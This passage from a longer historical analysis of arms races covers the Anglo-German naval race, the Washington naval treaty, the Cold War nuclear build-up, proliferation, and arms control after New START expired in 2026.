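The players in those experiments risked a few pounds, but governments that competed in battleships before the two world wars feared invasion or starvation if they fell behind. Good records of this competition exist because a battleship took two years or more to build and was hard to hide. They cover a race between two countries, its spread to about a dozen, and a treaty that limited the five strongest navies until the end of 1936.

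### A fleet two-thirds as strong

In 1889 Britain adopted the "two-power standard", under which the Royal Navy had to be stronger than the next two navies combined, at first those of France and Russia. Germany became a serious naval rival only after Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran its naval office, got two Navy Laws through parliament. The law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships and the law of 1900 for 38. The first law also set the pace of building and required each battleship to be replaced automatically after 25 years, which made it hard for later parliaments to cut the fleet.

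Tirpitz's plan did not require Germany to outbuild Britain. Sondhaus explains in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that many naval strategists believed a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent had an even chance of winning. According to Matthew Seligmann's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage?* (2016), Tirpitz calculated that if Germany had 60 battleships, Britain would need at least 90 to be certain of victory, and he thought Britain could neither afford nor crew that many. He expected Britain to accept Germany as a world power instead.

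The British were slow to respond. According to *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015), they planned mainly against France and Russia until well after 1906. But Japan had destroyed most of the Russian fleet in the war of 1904–05, and Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, which left Germany as its main rival.

### What HMS Dreadnought changed

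In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which carried ten 12-inch guns where earlier battleships had four. It could steam at 21 knots instead of 18, so it could either overwhelm an older ship or stay out of its reach. Other navies had to copy it. People soon measured naval strength by counting only "dreadnoughts" and battle cruisers. Battle cruisers had similar guns but gave up armour for speed.

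This new way of counting removed most of Britain's lead. In 1904 Britain had 39 battleships built or under construction and Germany had 24, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*. At the end of 1908, counting only the new types, Britain had ten and Germany nine. Britain still had far more of the older ships, but they were no match for the newest German ones.

The table shows how many dreadnoughts and battle cruisers each country included in its yearly building programme, based on the ships that Sondhaus lists.

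| Budget year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1905–06 | 4 | 0 |
| 1906–07 | 3 | 2 |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909–10 | 10 | 4 |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 |
| 1911–12 | 5 | 4 |
| 1912–13 | 5 | 2 |
| 1913–14 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 42 | 26 |

The British figure for 1909–10 includes two ships that Australia and New Zealand paid for. The German figures leave out the Blücher, a hybrid ship that experts still classify in different ways.

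Neither Britain nor Germany slowed its shipbuilding when the other did. Britain cut its programme from four ships to two between 1905 and 1908 because a new Liberal government wanted the money for social programmes. Germany's Navy Law of 1908 raised the German pace from three ships a year to four, and Tirpitz may have seen the British cuts as a chance to catch up. When the German programme dropped to two ships in 1912, Britain kept ordering five. Even so, Germany clearly copied British designs, and Britain clearly responded to the law of 1908.

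Naval spending rose in both Britain and Germany, but faster in Germany. German spending rose from £10.7 million in 1904 to £23.8 million in 1913, while British spending rose from £36.8 million to £48.8 million.

### The scare of 1909

The jump to ten ships in 1909–10 followed a mistake about German shipbuilding. In the autumn of 1908, the British naval attaché in Berlin reported that Germany had placed contracts for two battleships it was not due to order until April 1909. Trevor Dawson, of the arms company Vickers, went to look. When a shipyard in Danzig refused to let him in, he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw that work on a large battleship had begun. Argentine officials touring German yards as possible customers told the Admiralty much the same.

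The Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 of the new ships by the spring of 1912. It now feared that Germany would have 17, or even 21, to Britain's 18, but Germany actually had ten by then.

Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* shows that many of these intelligence reports were right, though some historians, including Paul Kennedy, have doubted their quality because the faster building never happened. Tirpitz admitted in March 1909 that he had promised two contracts early, and said he had done it to get a better price. But the Admiralty wrongly assumed that Germany would also finish these ships early. Its head of intelligence thought German yards could complete a battleship in little more than two years, when they took 36 to 40 months. British visitors had seen excellent shipyards and huge new gun factories, but they apparently knew little about the German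 navy's habit of changing designs during construction, or about the late deliveries from the companies with a monopoly on its armour.

The mistake was expensive. David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, who led the cabinet's opposition to naval spending, wanted to build only four ships in 1909, but the government ordered eight. Sondhaus's figures imply that building four would have given Britain a total of about 16 by the spring of 1912, or 60 percent more than Germany's actual ten. The Admiralty adopted that same margin in April 1909 to replace the two-power standard.

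Better information might have prevented this. In March 1909 Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, suggested that each country's naval attachés inspect the other's shipyards, but Germany refused. Sondhaus explains that Tirpitz didn't mind revealing how many ships he was building, but wanted to keep the size and quality of his newest designs secret. Coe and Vaynman describe this difficulty with inspections.

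### Why the two navies never reached a deal

By the end of 1909, Britain and Germany were close to agreeing on numbers. Tirpitz would accept 15 British ships for every 10 German ones, and the Admiralty wanted 16. But Germany also wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, and Britain refused because this would leave Germany free to defeat France and Russia. The same disagreement ended the last serious attempt at a deal, when the British war minister, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin in February 1912. Bönker doubts that the talks ever had a chance, since Tirpitz could block any agreement and Britain insisted on clear superiority.

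The naval race between Britain and Germany was not uncontrolled, because the two countries could have ended it by agreement. But Germany would limit its fleet only if Britain did not side with France and Russia, which shows how a race between two parties can be hard to settle without the consent of others.

Germany eventually slowed its naval building without an agreement. In the winter of 1911–12, its government decided to prioritize the army over the navy. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, traces this decision to the Agadir crisis of 1911, in which Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco and gained little. The crisis suggested that the navy was a poor means of political pressure and that a stronger army might do better. Russia was also recovering from its defeat by Japan. Finance was also a factor, because Britain could tax incomes and wealth, while the German central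 government relied mainly on consumption taxes and borrowed to pay for half of its dreadnoughts. German shipbuilding budgets fell by 15 percent after 1911, and army spending rose from £46.9 million in 1911 to £78.3 million in 1913.

### Dreadnoughts for everyone

The dreadnought gave smaller navies the same chance to start again that it gave Germany. Brazil laid down its first in April 1907, before Germany had started one. Races followed in the Adriatic, the Aegean and South America. Local rivalry, prestige and the arms trade played different parts in each.

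In the Adriatic, the main cause of the race was local rivalry. Austria-Hungary and Italy had been allies since 1882, but Stevenson describes an arms race between them from 1904 to 1911, in which both built Alpine forts and battleships. Both more than tripled their spending on shipbuilding in about nine years. Each also wanted to keep its standing as a great power. Foreign companies looking for orders had less influence than elsewhere because both countries built their dreadnoughts at home.

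This local race affected the larger one. The Austrian and Italian programmes made Britain worry about its position in the Mediterranean, which Sondhaus notes contributed to its decision in July 1909 to build the second four of its eight ships. In 1913 the Austrian and Italian navies planned a joint campaign against the French and British fleets there, using ships that each had built partly against the other.

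The Ottoman Empire and Greece had a more urgent quarrel. The Greek fleet had controlled the Aegean during the First Balkan War of 1912–13, and the two governments still disputed several islands afterwards. Neither country could build a dreadnought, so both depended on foreign shipyards. The Ottomans ordered one in Britain and bought another that was already under construction there. Greece ordered one in Germany and, in 1914, bought two older battleships from the United States because they were available immediately. Prestige also played a part, since Ottoman citizens had donated money for the ships, but the recent war is enough to explain most of the purchases.

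Prestige was more important in South America. Argentina and Chile had ended an earlier naval race with a pact in 1902, but the pact did not bind Brazil and so did not prevent Brazil from starting a new race. In 1904 the Brazilian legislature voted a large sum for the navy. Supporters hoped this would make the country an international power and counter the growth of its neighbours' fleets. After the launch of HMS Dreadnought, Brazil changed its plans and ordered dreadnoughts. Argentina then ordered two from American shipyards, and Chile ordered two from Armstrong Whitworth in England, which was also building for Brazil.

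Foreign shipbuilders made this possible because they could sell a modern battleship to a country that had never built one. Stevenson explains that private arms companies needed export orders to run their factories at full capacity, and that most were more committed to warships than to supplying armies. It is harder to show that these companies caused the races. Stevenson thinks business lobbies in Europe were too weak to push up arms production alone, and in all three regional races the buyers had their own reasons for wanting warships.

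The arms trade also connected races that were thousands of miles apart. Brazil sold its third dreadnought, the Rio de Janeiro, to the Ottoman Empire in December 1913, while the ship was still being built in England. Britain seized it in August 1914 and used it against Germany as HMS Agincourt. Tirpitz had seen this kind of danger in 1909, when people speculated that Britain might buy the two dreadnoughts it was building for Brazil. He drafted a naval agreement that year that would have limited how many ships Britain could buy as well as build.

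### The race on land

The armies of the great powers grew slowly in the early 1900s. The historian David Herrmann, whom 1914-1918-Online quotes, calls this a "steady peacetime development". Then a series of crises sped it up, and alliances spread the effects. Stevenson traces the main steps:

- In 1908–09 Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia, and Russia was too weak to resist. Russia reorganised its army in 1910 so that it could mobilise faster, which worried Germany and Austria-Hungary.
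- Germany passed an army law in 1912, after the Agadir crisis.
- In 1912–13 Serbia and Montenegro took territory from the Ottomans and threatened Austria-Hungary's southern border. This ended Hungarian resistance to a larger army and encouraged Germany to pass a second, bigger law.
- France responded to that law in 1913 by extending military service from two years to three.
- Russia approved its "Great Programme" in 1914, which would have raised its peacetime army from 1.3 million men to almost 1.9 million by 1917.

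Serbia's victories helped to keep French conscripts in the army for an extra year, even though Serbia was no threat to France. Alliances can limit arming, as in Richardson's model, but in Europe they also gave each country a reason to respond to its allies' quarrels. Stevenson finds the link between the Balkans and the Russian programme less direct than the other links.

The land race was especially dangerous because the German leaders expected to lose it. By the spring of 1914 Germany had carried out most of its 1913 law, while the French and Russian reforms would not take full effect until 1916 or 1917. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, said in June 1914 that the sooner war came, the better it would be for Germany. A limit on arms might have been worth more to Germany than to its rivals, but Germany had no reason to believe France and Russia would agree to one just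 as the balance was moving in their favour.

### Did the naval race help to cause the war?

Some historians doubt that the naval race drove British policy at all. They argue that the Admiralty was more concerned about France and Russia, and used public fear of Germany to get money. Seligmann replies that Britain had ordered 32 modern battleships by August 1914 and stationed all of those in service against Germany in the North Sea. His research on the 1909 scare shows that senior officials believed their own warnings. Reginald McKenna, the minister for the navy, had a record of opposing military spending and risked his career to demand more ships. The sceptics have a better case for the years before 1906, when Britain did have other navies in mind.

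Historians who accept that the race was real disagree about how far it caused the First World War. Sondhaus argues that Britain's commitment to winning it, which was firm by the spring of 1910, made war with Germany inevitable. This is hard to believe, because the naval race was losing momentum by 1914 and the war began with a crisis in the Balkans. Bönker concludes that the race created a hostility that left less room for diplomacy, but did not cause the decision for war.

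Stevenson puts more weight on the armies. He considers the land race necessary but not sufficient for the war, and critical for explaining its timing. *The Land Arms Race and World War I* (1998), a review of books by Herrmann and Stevenson, describes a wider move among historians away from treating the naval race as the most important.

1914-1918-Online argues that the naval race helped turn a European war into a world war by bringing in Britain and, indirectly, the Ottoman Empire. British leaders feared that if they stayed neutral, Germany would drive the French navy from the sea and then become too strong to resist. Britain's seizure of two Ottoman dreadnoughts infuriated the Ottoman public and strengthened the ministers who favoured Germany. But the Ottomans had already negotiated an alliance with Germany in late July, so the seizure probably did more to harden their support for Germany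 than to create it.

We would need statistics on many arms races to know whether they usually lead to war. But the events of 1914 do show that a race can do harm even after its outcome is clear. Britain had effectively won the naval race years earlier, but the suspicion remained.

### A limit for five navies

The First World War removed the German fleet, and the winners soon began competing with one another. The United States had approved a huge building programme in 1916, Japan planned a fleet based on eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, and Britain ordered larger ships in reply. No treaty limited any of them, so even if two had stopped, the third could have kept building. This probably met all three conditions for an uncontrolled race.

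A common rule stopped it. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap 30 American battleships and battle cruisers, including many still under construction. He also named the British and Japanese ships that should go. The treaty that followed in February 1922 allowed these total tonnages:

| Country | Battleships and battle cruisers (tons) | Usual ratio |
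|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.75 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.75 |

The last two ratios are the figures usually given, although 175,000 tons is closer to 1.67 on this scale. With a few exceptions, countries could build new battleships only to replace old ones, and no new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons.

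The treaty worked well for its main purpose. The three largest navies laid down no new battleships until 1937, apart from two that the treaty specifically allowed Britain to build. Cost was a strong reason to comply. Britain had large war debts, the American Congress was reluctant to pay for more ships, and Japan was spending close to a third of its national budget on its navy.

It also helped that battleships were easy to count. The treaty had no inspectors, but it named the ships each country could keep and required each government to tell the others when it laid down a replacement. Building a battleship in secret would have taken a large shipyard, thousands of workers and several years, giving rivals time to notice and respond. Tonnage was harder to check. When the Italian cruiser Gorizia needed repairs at Gibraltar in 1936, the British discovered it was well over the legal limit for cruisers.

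The treaty also barred its members from selling their warships to other navies and from seizing ships that their yards were building for other countries, as Britain had done in 1914.

Japan had wanted a higher ratio but accepted 60 percent of the American tonnage after the United States and Britain agreed not to fortify most of their islands in the western Pacific. Without strong bases nearby, either fleet would have had difficulty attacking Japan. This gave the defender the kind of advantage Jervis describes, and it allowed the three navies to accept a limit even though none could match the other two combined.

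### Cruisers, and Japan's departure

The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit how many cruisers a country could have. Navies therefore moved some of their competition from battleships to cruisers, and built many of the new cruisers as large as the treaty allowed.

A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to close this gap. France and Italy stayed away, and Britain and the United States, though friendly, could not agree on a common limit because they needed cruisers for different purposes. Britain wanted many small ones to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones that could cross the Pacific.

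The London treaty of 1930 did better, allowing the United States 18 large cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12, and also limiting smaller cruisers, destroyers and submarines. But France and Italy did not accept these limits, because Italy demanded equality with France and France refused. The treaty therefore let the United States, Britain or Japan exceed the limits if it felt threatened by the shipbuilding of a country that had not accepted them.

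The treaties divided the Japanese navy. The "Treaty Faction" defended the limits, while the "Fleet Faction", led by Admiral Katō Kanji, wanted a fleet equal to the American one in the western Pacific. The Fleet Faction gained influence after 1930, and Japan's occupation of Manchuria in 1931 worsened its relations with the other powers. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Under the treaty's terms, notice by one member ended it for all, so its limits expired at the end of 1936.

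The limits ended because one of the three main parties no longer accepted its share, and the others would neither grant it equality nor stay bound while it built freely. The gap in the rules for cruisers had weakened the limits, but neither that gap nor secret cheating ended them. Ships were easy to count, which helped reveal violations but could not keep a dissatisfied country in the agreement.

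Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in London in March 1936. It required them to share advance information about the number, size and guns of their new warships. Shipping Wonders of the World, a British magazine of the time, considered this one of the conference's outstanding achievements. The exchange of information went some way towards the openness Grey had wanted in 1909, but Japan had walked out of the conference in January. In 1937 Japan began building the Yamato, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, in great secrecy. The three signatories could not get assurances from Japan about the size of its new ships, so in 1938 they raised their own limit from 35,000 tons to 45,000.

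## The nuclear race and the spread of nuclear weapons

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. For most of the first fifteen years of the nuclear race, the United States knew little about what the Soviet Union was building, whereas the admirals of 1909 could count each other's battleships once they were afloat.

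The table shows the warheads in each country's military stockpile, excluding retired ones awaiting dismantlement. The official American figures from 1965 to 2015 come from *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021), by the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads. The other figures up to 2015 come from *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*. The 2026 figures are estimates by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, which the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date.

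| Year | United States | Soviet Union / Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | 0 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,144 | 5 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,235 | 180 |
| 1985 | 23,368 | 38,582 | 222 |
| 1995 | 10,904 | 18,179 | 234 |
| 2005 | 8,360 | 7,000 | 235 |
| 2015 | 4,571 | 4,500 | 260 |
| 2026 | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |

The Soviet figures are rough. For 1995, estimates run from about 18,000 to 27,000, partly because some of them include retired warheads.

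*Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) estimates that countries built about 125,000 nuclear warheads between 1945 and 2013, 97 percent of them American, Soviet or Russian. The race was mostly between two parties, who could have ended it by agreement, so it was not an uncontrolled race as defined above.

The United States at first led the nuclear build-up by six to ten years, according to the National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997), which puts the fastest growth at about 5,000 warheads a year. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967 and then shrank by a quarter over the next 18 years, while the Soviet stockpile grew about sixfold between 1965 and 1985. Harold Brown, the American defense secretary, complained in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build".

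That total is weaker evidence against the idea that rivals respond to each other than it looks, because it combines different kinds of weapons. The United States was retiring short-range and air-defence weapons while fitting several warheads to each of its long-range missiles, so the number of warheads that could reach the Soviet Union roughly doubled in the 1970s. Soviet planners had little reason to see this as a slowdown. A 1972 agreement had frozen the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, so both countries competed on warheads, as the navies of the 1920s had competed on cruisers.

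The large reduction came later, and treaties explain only part of it. The American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads in 1990 to 10,979 in 1994, but START, the first treaty to cut long-range weapons, only took effect in December 1994. In the autumn of 1991, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev had each announced large cuts in short-range weapons, without a treaty or inspections. Unilateral restraint worked in this case because the other side reciprocated and because the political conflict behind the arms race was ending.

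### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a warhead to the United States in about half an hour. It launched Sputnik in October. American intelligence agencies then badly misjudged how many of these missiles the Soviet Union would deploy.

The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) traces how U.S. intelligence overestimated the Soviet Union's long-range missile force. An estimate from December 1957 allowed for 500 operational missiles as early as mid-1960. In February 1960 the forecast for mid-1961 was 140 to 200 launchers, and it had barely changed when John F. Kennedy won the presidency that November after campaigning on the supposed gap. The U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) contains the new estimate from September 1961, which put the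 number at 10 to 25. Historians now usually put it at four.

The analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests but almost none about deployment. They knew that the Soviet Union could build many missiles and thought it had strong reasons to, so they assumed a large and steady build-up. They also decided that missile bases might exist even though they lacked evidence of them. A group of specialists concluded in April 1960 that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational site, but the official forecast did not change. The British Admiralty had made much the same mistake in 1909, when it estimated the size of Germany's fleet from the capacity of its shipyards.

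Institutional interests probably made American estimates of Soviet missiles less accurate. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, often gave higher figures than the other agencies, while the Army often gave lower ones. Even in September 1961, the head of Air Force intelligence believed the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers and would have 250 by mid-1963. The majority forecast of 75 to 125 was close to a later estimate of 105 to 120 for October 1963.

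Soviet leaders shared the blame for the arms race. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missiles to make up for having so few, and this encouraged the Americans to build more.

The false estimate of a missile gap helps to explain why the United States hurried to build missiles in 1961, but pressure from the Air Force and Congress, and a wish to stay ahead, better explain the final size of the force. Kennedy sped up the Polaris submarine and Minuteman missile programmes early in 1961, before the estimate was corrected. Robert McNamara, his defense secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. But the government knew by September 1961 that the gap was false, before it had deployed any Minuteman missiles, and it went on to deploy 1,000.

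The analysts later made the opposite error and underestimated the Soviet buildup. The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) found no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match American numbers of intercontinental weapons. By about 1970, the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States.

Satellite photographs, which began to arrive in August 1960, did much to correct the first mistake. They also made later treaties possible, because each side could count the other's launchers without its permission.

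### Readiness before safety

In the 1960s Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bomber force, kept some B-52s in the air day and night with hydrogen bombs on board. It feared that a surprise Soviet missile attack could otherwise destroy all its bombers on the ground, although the Soviet Union had hardly any missiles capable of such an attack at the start of the decade.

A B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, concluded in a secret 1969 review that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. Flights with nuclear weapons continued after the accident, and in January 1966 another B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium over farmland.

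McNamara then proposed ending the flights because new radars could give warning of an attack, missiles had taken over much of the bombers' job, and the flights were expensive. The military chiefs objected, and the two sides settled on four bombers a day. In January 1968 one of the four crashed near Thule in Greenland, and the conventional explosives in all its bombs detonated. Strategic Air Command stopped flying nuclear weapons on airborne alert only after this crash.

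The second case concerns bombers that waited on the ground loaded with nuclear weapons. In 1974 Sandia warned the government that an accident such as a fire might set off some older weapons, and urged it to modify or retire them. Many stayed on alert for years, including a short-range missile that worried the laboratories because its rocket fuel could burn and spread plutonium. In September 1980 a B-52 loaded with these missiles burned for about three hours at Grand Forks, North Dakota, while a strong wind kept the flames away from the weapons. The Pentagon took the missiles off the alert bombers in 1990, and President Bush ended the bomber alert in September 1991.

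Engineers have made nuclear weapons safer over time. Newer designs have electrical systems that fail safely in a fire, and many use explosives that are very hard to set off by accident. But these explosives are heavier for the same power, and the warheads on American Trident submarines still use the older kind.

These cases show that the race led people to accept a danger, but they don't show how large it was, because no accident in either country caused a nuclear explosion. Both cases are American, probably more because the United States has declassified so much than because the Soviet Union was more careful. In both, officials knew of the hazard for years and kept the weapons ready anyway. The change came after another accident in one case and as the Cold War was ending in the other.

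### Kennedy's fifteen or twenty-five

In March 1963 Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Four had them at the time: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have since joined them, bringing the total to nine. South Africa also had nuclear weapons briefly.

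Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and describing what might happen if such efforts failed. Governments then did a great deal to prevent it, so we can't tell from his forecast whether nuclear weapons would have spread to 25 countries if no one had tried to stop it.

The forecast reflected a fear that each country that built a bomb would force its rivals to build their own. The usual example is the chain from the Soviet Union to China, India and Pakistan, but some links are much stronger than others.

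The first is the weakest, because Soviet weapons did not prompt China's decision to build a bomb. Mao Zedong made that decision in January 1955, when the Soviet Union was China's ally. He was worried about the United States, which had hinted at using nuclear weapons in the Korean War and was confronting China over Taiwan. The Soviet Union helped the Chinese programme with technology and training until 1959. It later became an enemy, which may help to explain why China's stockpile grew from 5 warheads in 1965 to 180 in 1975.

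China influenced India's nuclear program. It defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb in October 1964, and within weeks the Indian government approved research on a nuclear explosive. But India didn't test one until May 1974, and it waited until 1998 to test again and declare itself a nuclear power. A government reacting mainly to a military threat would probably have moved faster. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that domestic politics better explains the 1974 test, since Indira Gandhi's government was in trouble at home and the test made it more popular.

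The link from India to Pakistan is the strongest. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto launched Pakistan's weapons programme in January 1972, weeks after India defeated his country and helped its eastern half break away as Bangladesh. India had not yet tested a nuclear device, so he was responding to its army as well as to its nuclear work. Pakistan's 1998 tests were an obvious response to India's. India tested on 11 and 13 May, and Pakistan followed on 28 May.

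A neighbour's bomb seems to make a nuclear programme more likely without making it inevitable. People remember this chain of programmes because it continued, so it is easy to read too much into it. China's bomb also frightened Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, but none of them has nuclear weapons today, and Israel's arsenal did not lead to an Egyptian one.

Sellers, rather than threats, also drove some of the spread of nuclear weapons technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment, sold equipment and designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea. None of these countries had a quarrel with Pakistan that could explain their interest.

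The countries in the chain also did not try to match their rivals. China's stockpile grew only from 180 to 260 warheads between 1975 and 2015, while the Soviet, later Russian, stockpile doubled and then fell by almost 90%. India now has about 190 warheads and Pakistan about 170. For decades, these governments apparently wanted only enough weapons to retaliate. Richardson's equations would have predicted much larger buildups.

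### What held the others back

The first obstacle to the spread of nuclear weapons is obtaining the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a bomb needs. Making either takes large, expensive plants. Most of the money for the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, went on such plants rather than on designing the bomb. The need for these plants stops poor countries from building a bomb and gives other countries time to notice an attempt. This obstacle has weakened as the technology has spread, and it never applied to countries such as West Germany, Japan and Sweden, which had the industry to build bombs if they chose.

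Many of the richer countries had less need for a bomb because an ally protected them, and that ally could threaten to withdraw its protection if they tried to build one. South Korea began a secret programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing troops, and dropped it after Washington called the whole alliance into question. American pressure also twice ended Taiwan's work on a bomb. But Britain, France and China all started nuclear programmes despite having nuclear-armed allies, because they doubted that the ally would risk its cities to defend them or wanted influence of their own.

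The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, set common rules for most of the world. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and to accept inspections of their nuclear material. The five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 promised to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea is the only country to have joined as a country without nuclear weapons and then built them. It announced its withdrawal in 2003.

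A government that doesn't want a bomb is more likely to sign a promise not to build one, so not every signatory's restraint can be credited to the treaty. The treaty probably helped most where rivals were in a stag hunt, because inspections could give each of them more confidence that the others weren't building bombs. Early inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared, and after the 1991 Gulf War it emerged that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a large secret programme. Inspectors later gained wider powers in the countries that agreed to them.

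The superpowers worked together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons even while they raced each other. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. Moscow told Washington, and both governments pressed South Africa not to hold a test. South Africa held off but continued its weapons program in secret. According to the Brookings Institution's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998), it built six weapons between 1979 and 1989 and dismantled them in 1990 and 1991.

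South Africa gave up its weapons as the war in Angola wound down and apartheid was ending. Other countries stopped for other reasons:

- Sweden had planned a bomb since the late 1940s and abandoned the idea in the 1960s. The weapon would have taken money from the rest of its armed forces, and many Swedes opposed it.
- Argentina and Brazil, old rivals with unsafeguarded enrichment plants, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other.
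- Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet weapons and sent them to Russia. Ukraine, the last to agree, did so in 1994 in return for assurances about its borders that Russia later broke.
- Libya handed over the equipment it had bought from Khan's network after a deal with Britain and the United States in 2003.

It is hard to tell which restraint did most to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, because the same countries usually faced several at once. West Germany, for example, had American protection, signed the NPT and accepted inspectors. Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea all built nuclear weapons. Each lacked an ally whose nuclear protection it trusted when it decided to build them, and none was bound by treaty inspections that worked. But many other countries without a protector never tried to build a bomb, so the lack of a protector is at best part of the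 explanation.

Nuclear weapons spread slowly enough for outsiders to intervene country by country. It also helped that a country that built a bomb late did not deprive the others of theirs. A government could decide in 1968 to do without nuclear weapons and change its mind ten years later, but a company or country that expects a rival to win a race outright may not think it has that choice.

### After New START

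New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) describes its terms. Each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and could have up to 800 launchers and bombers in total, so that neither could keep a large reserve ready for a sudden expansion. Inspectors could also arrive at short notice and count the warheads on a missile, which no earlier treaty had allowed.

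Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty over American support for Ukraine and said that Britain and France would have to join future talks, but it promised to respect the treaty's limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to them for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea but did not take up the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

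The three largest nuclear powers want different terms for a new treaty. The United States wants to include China because it may have to deter China and Russia at once. Russia wants to count British and French weapons because both countries are American allies. China has long argued that the United States and Russia should make deep cuts first, because its stockpile is about a sixth the size of the American one. Any limit among the three also faces the parity problem for three rivals described earlier.

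The world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles, according to the newest figures, in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The United States and Russia had 83 percent of the usable warheads, and China had about 620. Kristensen and colleagues give 290 for France, 225 for Britain, 90 for Israel and about 60 for North Korea.

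The number of usable warheads rose by roughly 130 in a year. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), this was the ninth annual increase in a row. But in *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) attribute part of this rise to a new assessment of Russian forces, so not all of these warheads are new.

Diplomacy since February has produced little. Early reports described a six-month understanding not to do anything drastic, but the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) quotes an American official, Christopher Yeaw, saying "I know of no such agreement". Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said in February that Russia would hold its forces steady for now if the United States did. In August, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant,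 reported that Washington had refused to discuss keeping the old limits.

In March Emmanuel Macron announced that France would add warheads and stop publishing their number. The NPT's review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* attributes the failure to a dispute over Iran. American delegates insisted on language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected it and wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) adds that the five recognised nuclear powers were unwilling to talk seriously about disarmament.

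On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first meeting of the three. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that they agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limits. Trump said that China had responded to a request to stop building weapons by asking whether the United States would give up 2,000 of its own. But Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate. This may mean that China's position is changing, or Xi may have left the demand out only to be polite as host.

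### Is it a three-way race?

Arms control groups think a race has begun or soon will. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball writes that the major nuclear powers are already racing to improve their arsenals and in some cases to expand them. In *The End of New START*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) expects any build-up to be more complex than the Cold War race because China is now involved.

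*Three Truths About the End of New START*, by Heather Williams of the Washington think tank CSIS, denies that the treaty's end means the start of a race. Williams defines a race as a cycle in which each side builds in direct response to the other. She points out that since 2010 China has increased its ICBMs by 88 percent, while the United States has cut its own by 11 percent. China therefore can't have been copying an American build-up.

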